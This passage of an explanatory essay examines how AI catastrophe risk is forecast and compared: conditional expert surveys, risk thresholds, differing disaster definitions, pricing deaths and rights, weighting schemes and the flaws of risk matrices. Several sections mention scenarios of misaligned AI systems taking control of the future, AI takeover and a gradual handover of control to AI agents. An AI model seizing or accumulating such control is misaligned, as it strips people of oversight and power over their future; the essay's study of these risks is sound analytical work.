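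| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Because respondents assume the scenario happens, the table shows its danger separately from its likelihood.

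But the comparison doesn't show that speed causes the extra deaths. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A world with rapid progress might also have a fiercer arms race or weaker regulation, which could account for part of the danger. Respondents did argue that speed itself adds danger because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed 10% of humanity.

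The label "slow" is also open to dispute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the slowest scenario in an earlier round came close to AGI by 2030. If respondents pictured the slow scenario that way in 2026, its 1% risk by 2050 doesn't apply to a world where AI stalls, and the risk could differ more than fivefold between stalling and rapid progress.

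### Assuming the catastrophe and asking what caused it

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and got 75 responses. They fixed the outcome in a different way, by asking respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to divide 100% among five scenarios that might have caused it and an option for "other scenarios". Three of the five involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, in one case after a fast takeoff.

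Assuming that every scenario ended in existential catastrophe holds severity constant, so respondents don't have to decide whether a takeover is worse than a war. The median shares for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. This suggests that researchers in 2021 had no shared view of which scenario to worry about, so the similar medians are poor evidence that the scenarios are equally likely.

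The shares also don't measure the overall danger. A 12% share amounts to a 1.2% probability if the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10%, but 0.012% if that chance is 0.1%. A scenario can have a large share because it is likely or because it is deadly, so the shares don't rank scenarios by impact.

The definition also caused trouble. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this included a nuclear war that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The researchers agreed, and said they should have made this clearer in the survey.

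Another commenter objected that the definition therefore covered both too much AI and too little, so knowing the probability of going wrong wouldn't tell anyone whether to shut down AI research or give it more money. The researchers accepted this, but replied that they had wanted to know only what respondents thought had gone wrong, and that another survey covered what to do about it. That is a fair answer, but they had also hoped to show which scenarios deserved more detailed research, and nearly equal medians don't narrow the choice much. They concluded that researchers should explore all of the scenarios further, including those in "other scenarios" that nobody had written up.

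### Risk thresholds

Companies and regulators can turn a fixed outcome into a rule by setting a maximum probability for it. This gives a risk threshold, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people". The aviation standard for catastrophic failures has the same form. Stelling and colleagues call this a company's risk tolerance. To act on it, they say, the company should pick a measurable sign of danger, such as a model reaching a certain score on a test, and a measurable standard that the company's safeguards must then meet.

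Suppose that the company in this invented example estimates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such an attack if it releases a model that passes a biology test without any safeguards. If risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts that the safeguards block, they must block at least 99%:

$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.0001$$

If the company can't show that its safeguards do this, Stelling and colleagues think it should commit to pausing development or deployment. They also recommend a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

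Few of the twelve companies come close to this. Stelling and colleagues found that several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. The gap now has legal consequences, because companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, but vague wording makes violations hard to prove.

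Some laws do specify a harm precisely. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They took these figures from the definitions of "critical incident" or "critical risk" in certain frontier AI laws. Such a figure is enough to decide which incidents count, but a regulator also needs a maximum probability to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

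### Different definitions, different probabilities

Thresholds and forecasts are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome. Even for smaller disasters, forecasting sites define the outcome differently. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a Manifold question on whether damage will reach $1 billion, counting each death as $10 million. An event with 60 deaths and $500 million in damage would meet the Manifold criterion but neither of the Metaculus ones.

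The table compares four definitions. In the first three, either the deaths or the financial loss would be enough.

| Outcome | Deaths | Financial loss | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction, 135 Metaculus users | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | 75% before 2032 |
| Major harm driven by AI, experts on the 2026 panel | At least 50 | $100 billion | 62% by 2050 |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, Delphi panel | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | 21.5% by 2030 |
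| Catastrophe caused by AI, experts in the 2022 tournament | Over 10% of humanity | Doesn't count | 0.35% by 2030 |

The last two figures seem to contradict each other, since the first is about 60 times the second. The first is also more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the tournament's lower probabilities to its stricter definition, which required about 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in their own.

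It's probably a large part of the reason, but there are others. Financial losses or the global collapse of democracy could also reach the Delphi study's catastrophic level, but neither would count in the tournament. The Delphi figures are means, while the tournament's are medians. If nine experts say 0.1% and the tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 5.1%. The panels also had different members and answered three years apart, and AI advanced a great deal in between.

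The 2026 panel better isolates the effect of the definition, because the same survey covered both sizes of harm. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, but gave the death of 10% of humanity by then only a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the pace of AI progress. A newspaper could therefore report either that these experts expect an AI disaster or that they think one very unlikely.

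### What a fixed outcome leaves out

A question with a fixed threshold treats all outcomes below it alike. A disaster that killed 9% of humanity would be by far the deadliest in history, but the tournament's catastrophe question would resolve as "no", just as it would if AI harmed nobody. The five-year limit also excludes slow disasters. If AI failures killed 100 million people a year for twenty years, two billion people would die, but the question would still resolve as "no" because only about 6% of the world's population would die in any five-year period.

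Near misses have already happened on questions about less deadly outcomes. The 2026 panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute applied a clear rule correctly, but anyone who reads only the result will miss a major government intervention.

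Outcomes that aren't measured in deaths are harder to include. One reader of the tournament results asked why the questions covered mass death but not a permanent loss of control over the future. Hadshar hadn't helped to choose the questions, but guessed that death was easier to define precisely. If so, the method favours harms that people can count, and a gradual handover of control to AI agents could again go unmeasured.

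The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem in a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or lasting collapse, such as a population that stays below one million for a million years. One commenter, who considered an AI takeover a serious possibility, thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. He thought a typical takeover would leave some people alive and the economy growing very fast.

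Forecasters can reduce these omissions by asking about several outcomes. A series of death tolls, like the one in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, would recover much of the risk curve and include the disaster that kills 9%. Separate questions can cover other kinds of harm. For instance, the 2026 panel's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. They gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 in the same scenario. These probabilities don't show which outcome would be worse.

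## Whether unlike harms can be placed on one scale

Nearly everyone would consider the death of 10% of humanity worse than two large democracies becoming authoritarian, without needing a common unit to compare them. The comparison is harder when neither outcome is so extreme. People could reasonably disagree about whether one government using AI surveillance to end free elections permanently would be worse than an AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people, or a financial crash that cost $1 trillion. Philosophers call two kinds of value incommensurable when no single unit measures both, which means people can still rank particular cases but can't calculate the ranking.

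### Gaps in knowledge and disagreements about value

One AI system can cause several kinds of harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk prediction system in the Netherlands that wrongly identified thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits. The families lost money and were treated unequally. Auditors can add up the money, but people who know every detail of the case can still disagree about how much worse the unequal treatment made it. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) mentions public benefits and asylum as areas where AI decisions can profoundly affect people's rights.

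Most scenarios also mix gains with losses. A benefits system that settles claims in a minute instead of three months helps most applicants, even if it wrongly rejects a few. Researchers can measure both effects, but they can't determine by measurement whether shorter waits for 10,000 people make up for one family losing its home. EU law sometimes resolves such trade-offs according to a system's purpose. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work but allows them for medical or security reasons, although the intrusion is just as great.

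The size of a harm also depends on whose perspective counts. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, and companies that supply computing power as minimally vulnerable to most of them. Such a company could honestly report a small impact where the public would report a large one. The panel also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the rubric's ten areas of harm covers AI systems or animals. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the human rights area, which the experts found difficult. Ignorance and disagreement about value are hard to separate here, because nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, and people who thought it could might still disagree about how to weigh its suffering against a person's.

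Whether an outcome counts as a harm or a benefit can depend on the baseline. Suppose the benefits system wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims, while the clerks it replaced rejected 3%. The system prevents harm if the baseline is the clerks' error rate, but it wrongs one in fifty people with valid claims if the baseline is what they are legally owed. Better records would show how many mistakes the clerks made, but they wouldn't settle which baseline is right.

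The time horizon raises a similar problem. If AI kept an authoritarian government in power for a century, most of the harm would come after a five-year forecast had ended. How long such a government would last is an open factual question, but how much weight to give its later victims is largely a value judgment. Economists usually discount future losses by a fixed percentage each year. At 3%, a loss of $1 trillion a hundred years from now counts as about $52 billion today, and at 1% as about $370 billion. Part of the discount reflects an expectation that later generations will be richer, which evidence can support or undermine, but evidence can't show whether a death in 2126 matters less than one today.

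Society's response is hard to rate mainly because raters don't know what it will be. If AI agents replaced most call-centre workers, the harm would depend on how fast other jobs appeared and how generously governments supported people in the meantime. Raters also need to agree on whether to include that response in their ratings. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the AI Act as first judging a system's risk without regulation, then deciding whether regulation would reduce that risk enough to justify the cost.

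### The price of a death in the Delphi rubric

Putting different harms on the same five levels in a survey settles some of these questions in advance, whether or not the designers intend it. In the Delphi rubric, catastrophic harm starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which implies that one death is equivalent to $100,000 in losses.

US agencies use a much higher figure, called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, regularly updated) describes it as the cost people are willing to bear to reduce risks that could lead to death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the department's current official value, for 2025, and it is 142 times the price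 in the rubric. At that value, 1 million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion to only about 7,000 deaths.

The implied price isn't constant either. The full rubric, which MIT FutureTech has published, gives these rates at the boundaries between levels:

| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
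| Start of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| End of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Start of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The last two rows differ because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold for financial loss but not the upper limit of "severe". This multiplied the implied price at the top level by ten, bringing it closer to the official value, although they made the change for other reasons.

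The rubric doesn't explicitly set a price on a death, and its levels are broad enough that two harms in the same level need not be equal. But it does rank harms in different levels. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths is catastrophic, while an attack that kills 900,000 people and has no other effects is only severe. That order makes sense only if a death counts for less than about $111,000. In practice, such an attack would almost certainly cost over $100 billion as well, which would make it catastrophic because the rubric uses the highest level reached. The low price therefore matters mainly for purely financial harm, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud.

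The official value of a life follows prices and incomes, and has risen from $9.1 million in 2012, so it isn't a neutral measure of what a life is worth. A worldwide figure based on what people can pay would be lower because many people are poor, which is a bad reason to count their deaths for less. Regulators also disagree about whether age should matter. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million, and withdrew it in February 2026. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Surveys can show how much parents would pay to protect a child, but they can't show whether that amount should decide how much the child's death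 counts.

### Putting a price on rights

The AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial, alongside harm to health and safety. Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons why harm to rights is hard to measure. If a company secretly monitors someone's data, that person may have no injury or financial loss to show, only less control over their life and a fear of what might happen next. A house can be worth more to its owner than its market price. One widely used system can also affect millions of people, so an assessor would have to trace a huge number of separate effects.

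Gasiola and colleagues consider the choice of unit a more fundamental problem than these problems of measurement. Money works fairly well for the right to property or the freedom to run a business, but it does not fit free expression, democracy or the rule of law. They report that the European Commission, in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, said it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. The Commission did estimate companies' compliance costs, at around €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system.

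Courts have nonetheless put prices on some rights, because a judge awarding damages has to choose an amount. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The Delphi rubric caps "minor" harm at a privacy breach affecting 1,000 people or a loss of $1 million, which implies $1,000 a person. It caps "substantial" harm at 1 million people or $100 million, which implies $100 a person. The court's €400 lies between the two, so the rubric matches an official price more closely for privacy than for death. That may be luck, since this is only one award, and damages compensate the victim without covering wider effects on society. No comparable award exists for the loss of democracy, which might also remove the independent courts that could grant one.

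Some researchers have designed scores for rights instead. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents a tool called FRIAct, which combines a questionnaire about an AI system and the people it affects with a matrix that scores the impact on specific rights. These scores are useful because they make assessors consider each right in turn, but they don't solve the problem of finding a common unit for different harms. If wrongful detention scores 8 and a data breach scores 2, either someone has decided that one detention is as bad as four breaches or the numbers only rank the harms.

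### Weights and break-even prices

Multi-criteria analysis is a method for making such decisions openly. An analyst scores each scenario $x_j$ on each kind of harm $j$, gives each kind a weight $w_j$, and adds up the results:

$$\text{total} = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Weights have no meaning without the scales they apply to, so a committee that agrees to give lives and money equal weight has not settled how many dollars a life is worth. Suppose that deaths and financial losses are each scored from 0 to 100 and weighted equally. If 100 stands for 1 million deaths on one scale and $100 billion on the other, the analyst has priced a death at $100,000. If the top of the financial scale is $14.2 trillion instead, that price rises to $14.2 million.

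Fortunately, people don't always have to agree on a price. In an invented example, a fast takeoff kills 1 million people and costs $0.5 trillion, while the spread of AI agents kills nobody and costs $2 trillion. If $v$ is the price of a death, the two are equally bad when

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times v + \$0.5 \text{ trillion} = \$2 \text{ trillion}, \qquad \text{so } v = \$1.5 \text{ million}$$

Anyone who values a life at more than $1.5 million should consider the takeoff worse. It ranks first at the official value and second at the rubric's $100,000, but two people who disagree over whether a life is worth $5 million or $15 million would rank the scenarios the same way. The same approach can include a harm that nobody knows how to price. At the official value, the takeoff is equivalent to a loss of $14.7 trillion. If the agents also left one company with control over most of the economy, that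 concentration of power would have to be worse than losing another $12.7 trillion to reverse the ranking. Judging whether it is that bad is still hard, but it's easier than putting an exact price on power.

In other cases the result depends almost entirely on the weights. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* compares combinations of policies against harms such as political manipulation by AI. Each combination gains points for reducing harm and for public support and loses points for cost. With equal weights, the method selected only a few cheap, popular policies, but it selected many varied ones when harm reduction had more weight. The researchers consider the adjustable weights an advantage, because policymakers can see which policies each set of priorities leads to. Showing the weights is more honest than hiding them, but policymakers still have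 to decide which ones to use.

### Ordering harms without numbers

Since the exact numbers are so contentious, some researchers only rank harms. Gasiola and colleagues think this can work for rights. A court ranks two interests when it decides that someone's data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, and they suggest that observers could work out the court's weights from enough such decisions. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) offers elements of a template for the rights assessments that the Act requires, and Gasiola and colleagues list Mantelero's work among the proposals that take a similar approach. But the ranking can change with the facts of each dispute, and no court has had to compare harms as large as a million deaths and the end of free elections.

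Vei and colleagues apply the idea to AI incidents. They argue that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently. They instead apply ordered severity levels to incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. They adapt the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to describe how concentrated each type of harm is across these levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need attention most urgently.

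They report that the ranking was stable when they added errors to the labels, changed the number of annotations or used different severity orderings. It is reassuring that errors had little effect, because raters make mistakes, but the stability under different orderings is harder to interpret. A measure of severity should presumably change if people change their minds about what is severe.

Ordering harms also doesn't remove the need for an exchange rate between unlike ones. Someone still has to decide whether a manipulated local election is worse than a broken leg. Even a complete order of single harms doesn't rank combinations of them, and the scenarios that planners compare involve many harms at once. People may agree that a death is worse than a lost job without agreeing on whether it's worse than 10,000 lost jobs. Incident databases contain no takeoffs, so this method is better suited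 to the harms of systems already in use.

### Intensity, breadth and the number of victims

Experiments suggest that people give too little weight to the number of victims when they make a single overall judgement of harm. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk but 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk, which suggests that people valued saving a life less when many others were in danger.

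This is a problem for ratings of AI scenarios, because an expert who considers a disaster with 100 million deaths only slightly worse than one with 1 million will underrate the most extreme outcomes. The Delphi rubric has a similar pattern. Between the start of "severe" and the start of "catastrophic", deaths increase 10,000-fold but financial losses only 1,000-fold, so each death is treated as equivalent to a tenth as much financial loss. The designers may have just chosen round numbers, but the effect on the ratings is the same.

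One remedy is to rate intensity and breadth separately, as the policy simulation study does with its scores for severity and magnitude. The magnitude scale runs from "a small number of people" (1) to "the majority of people in society" (5), so raters can't forget about the number of victims. But the researchers combine the changes in the two scores with weights of 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for magnitude. Applying those weights to the scores themselves gives the following results:

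| Harm | Severity | Magnitude | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, affects most people | 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Extreme, affects a few people | 5 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Extreme, affects most people | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, the first two harms would tie at 3. The researchers chose to favour severity, in line with earlier work on prioritising risks, and say other analysts could choose differently. A bigger problem, shown in the third row, is that going from a few victims to most of the population raises the score by only 1.4 points. In the United States, where the study's scenarios take place, that change could mean over 100 million more victims.

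Adding the scores also makes each policy's calculated benefit independent of how many people it helps. A policy that lowers severity from 4 to 3 without changing magnitude gains 0.65 points whether the harm affects a small town or most of the country. Separate ratings make raters consider the number of victims, but adding the ratings loses much of that benefit.

### Profiles of several scores

Analysts can also keep the scores separate and give decision-makers a profile of each scenario, with one score each for deaths, financial loss, lost rights and concentrated power. Kaplan and Garrick treated unlike kinds of damage this way. If one scenario is worse than another on every score, it is worse overall whatever the weights, so nobody has to agree on them.

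Unfortunately, this becomes less likely as the number of scores increases. If each score is equally likely to favour either of two scenarios, independently of the others, the chance that one scenario is worse on all $k$ scores is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

The chance is 1 in 8 for four scores and 1 in 512 for the ten areas of the Delphi rubric. The true chance is higher because real harms tend to occur together; a war, for example, also destroys property and restricts rights. But a detailed profile will often leave the hardest comparisons to the reader.

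Readers may also pay more attention to the entries with numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this criticism in January 2026, when it stopped putting a monetary value on the deaths and illnesses that limits on fine particles and ozone prevent, but still estimated the costs to industry. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency argued its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". For example, under President Biden, the EPA had estimated that a rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032, with up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026).

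An EPA spokeswoman said the agency could still value people's health without expressing it in dollars. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), law professor Richard Revesz replies that benefits are easier to ignore when only costs have a dollar figure. Joseph Goffman, a former EPA official, told Hirji that the agency could have published a range of estimates, as it had before.

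Goffman's suggestion seems better than leaving the entry blank. A range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and a reader can check whether the decision would change anywhere within it. Analysts of AI scenarios could give ranges for deaths and financial losses, describe the loss of rights in words, and work out how severe that loss would have to be to change the ranking.

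## Whether products, averages and risk matrices rank scenarios correctly

People who agree on how severe each scenario would be can still rank the scenarios differently, because there are several ways to combine severity with likelihood. Two conditions from Kilian's 2022 survey are a good test of these methods. Respondents thought centralised diffusion, in which one developer is ahead, would be worse but much less likely than multipolar diffusion, in which several leading companies are level.

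| Condition | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar diffusion | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Centralised diffusion | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Multipolar diffusion ranks first by either rule. Kilian and colleagues kept impact and likelihood separate, so this isn't their ranking, but readers could easily calculate it from their results. The two rules' agreement isn't very reassuring, because both use the impact scores as given.

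### Linear and logarithmic scores

Many severity scales are closer to logarithmic, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, on which each step up multiplies the size by the same factor. Suppose the top of the impact scale is $R$ times as bad as the bottom. A score of $s$ then stands for $R^s$ times the harm at the bottom, and centralised diffusion has the larger expected harm when

$$0.38 \times R^{0.75} > 0.66 \times R^{0.56}, \qquad \text{so } R > \left(\frac{0.66}{0.38}\right)^{1/0.19} \approx 18$$

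Respondents chose from five answers, so a factor of 18 over the four steps from lowest to highest makes each answer about twice as bad as the one below it. The steps in the Delphi rubric are much larger. "Severe" harm starts at 100 times as many deaths as "substantial" harm, and "catastrophic" harm at 10,000 times as many as "severe".

A logarithmic reading doesn't quite fit Kilian's scale, because the lowest answers describe conditions that improve security and a logarithmic scale can't represent benefits. But the order can also reverse on a linear scale. If "no effect" is at 0.5 and only the part of the score above that counts as harm, multiplying harm by likelihood gives 0.06 × 0.66 ≈ 0.04 for multipolar diffusion and 0.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.10 for centralised diffusion. Multipolar diffusion ranks higher only if the point of zero harm is below about 0.30 on the scale. Respondents didn't say where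 zero was or how large the steps were, so we can't tell from their ratings which condition deserves more attention.

Adding the scores is right when both scales are logarithmic, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log(p \times L) = \log p + \log L$$

In an invented example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 stand for probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and for losses of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion.

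| Scenario | Expected loss | Sum of scores | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $1 billion | $100 million | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 1% chance of losing $10 billion | $100 million | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion | $100 million | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The three scenarios have equal expected losses and equal sums of scores, but multiplying the scores ranks the one with a 1% chance first. Multiplying logarithmic scores favours scenarios with two middling scores over those with one high and one low score. This lowers the ranking of a fast takeoff if raters think it is very severe but unlikely.

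The steps on the two scales also have to be the same size. If a step in likelihood multiplies the probability by 5 and a step in severity multiplies the loss by 10, a point of severity should count for log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 points of likelihood. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) discusses a US Army matrix with such weights, 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence. The published cells fit a weighted sum, although Wall describes the weighted scores as multiplied together. For example, an "almost certain" (5) and "catastrophic" (4) event gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. Multiplying the weighted scores would give 0.24 times the product of the unweighted scores, so the weights wouldn't change the ranking.

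The Army's weights make one step in consequence count as much in the sum as one and a half steps in likelihood. If each likelihood step multiplied likelihood by 5, each consequence step would have to multiply consequence by about 11. Wall found no explanation for the scores or the weights, so users cannot tell whether the Army intended this.

An average puts scenarios in the same order as a sum, so averaging Kilian's impact and likelihood scores would be correct if both scales were logarithmic with equal steps. The likelihood scale isn't, and its top step, from "likely" to "very likely", is less than a factor of 2. Krisper (2021) warns in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* about mixing scales like this, because a one-point rise in the total could mean a slightly higher probability or a tenfold increase in harm.

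Krisper also objects to adding ordinal ranks. His main example is ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Engineers rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it, then add the three ranks. A total of up to 6 puts the hazard in the lowest safety class, and totals of 7 to 10 put it in classes A to D. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. If they are, and the steps are equal, adding the ranks is legitimate because they measure more than order.

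The harder problem is whether engineers can apply the steps consistently. One exposure rank in the standard covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those an average driver meets once a month or more often. A situation that occurs eight times a year could go in either. According to Krisper, moving a product from class D to class C halves the development effort, so a company has a strong reason to prefer the lower rank.

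### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix avoids explicit arithmetic, but it can still rank scenarios in the wrong order. For example, a two-by-two matrix that splits both of Kilian's scales at 0.5 would rate multipolar diffusion "high" and centralised diffusion "medium". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) tested how well such ratings match the product of probability and severity and found several serious problems.

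One problem is poor resolution. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Two risks in the same cell tie, and even risks in different cells may be hard to compare. With both scales running from 0 to 1, the two-by-two matrix rates a risk with probability 0.9 and severity 0.1 "medium" and a risk with 0.4 for both "low", although the first has the smaller product (0.09 versus 0.16).

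A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem Cox calls range compression. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article for petroleum engineers, describes a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million. A $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's after the Macondo oil well blowout, would get the same score as a loss 2,500 times smaller. Matrices for AI can have the same problem. The Delphi panel's top level, for example, includes both a $100 billion fraud and human extinction.

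Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6, and the plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. The car therefore ranks higher, although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper puts the car's yearly leak at about 100 litres, so the reversal is worse than he reports. Both scales are roughly logarithmic, so the scores can be added instead, which gives 5 for each vehicle. This removes the reversal, but the categories are too wide to separate leaks that differ almost eightfold.

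When scores are multiplied, the ranking can depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst score. JPT summarises a review of 30 oil industry papers, five of which used low numbers for the worst risks, while the rest used high ones. Suppose 5 is the worst score, a fast takeoff gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the spread of AI agents gets 3 for both. The products are 5 and 9, so the spread of agents ranks first. If the scale is reversed, the takeoff gets 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and the spread of agents still gets 3 for both. The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower one is now worse, so the takeoff ranks first. Adding the scores gives a tie on either scale.

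Cox also set three requirements for colouring a matrix as consistently as possible, which Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains. Every risk in the top category (red) must have a larger product than every risk in the bottom one (green). A small increase in probability and severity must not move a risk straight from green to red. Risks with equal products should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. Cox proved that a matrix can meet all three requirements only if the whole bottom row and left-hand column are green. For three-by-three and four-by-four matrices with three colours, only one colouring works.

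That colouring would be alarming for AI. In a four-by-four matrix with equal steps, the bottom row covers every probability from 0 to 25%. A 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is therefore green, while a risk with 0.3 for both probability and severity is yellow. The products are 0.24 and 0.09, so even a matrix that meets Cox's requirements ranks this pair in the wrong order, because he requires only that red risks be larger than green ones. No single colour can be accurate for a row that includes both 24% and almost zero.

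Logarithmic categories help a lot. If the lowest likelihood category runs from 0.01% to 0.1% instead of starting at zero, even the smallest product in the bottom right-hand cell can exceed the largest in the bottom left, so the bottom row doesn't have to be green. But a category labelled "less than 0.1%" brings the problem back, because it extends down to zero.

### When the worst scenarios are the least likely

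Cox's most damaging example involves risks that are less likely the more severe they are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, give its general form, in which frequency and severity add up to a constant. Suppose that the constant is 0.75, so that

$$\text{severity} = 0.75 - \text{probability}$$

and the matrix has two rows and two columns, split at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both values are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is.

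| Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk on the line, including those in the table, has a smaller product than every low one. On this line, a medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, and its product is less than 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and its product is never below 0.125. Someone who uses the matrix to choose between a medium risk and a low one will be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". Any constant between 0.5 and 1 gives the same result.

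AI scenarios could well follow this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for example, judged the smaller of its two AI disasters far more likely than the larger one, which kills 10% of humanity. The choice of scenarios may strengthen the pattern, because few people write about AI scenarios that are both improbable and mild, and governments would probably have acted already on any that were both likely and catastrophic. The remaining scenarios are mostly severe but unlikely, or likely but fairly mild.

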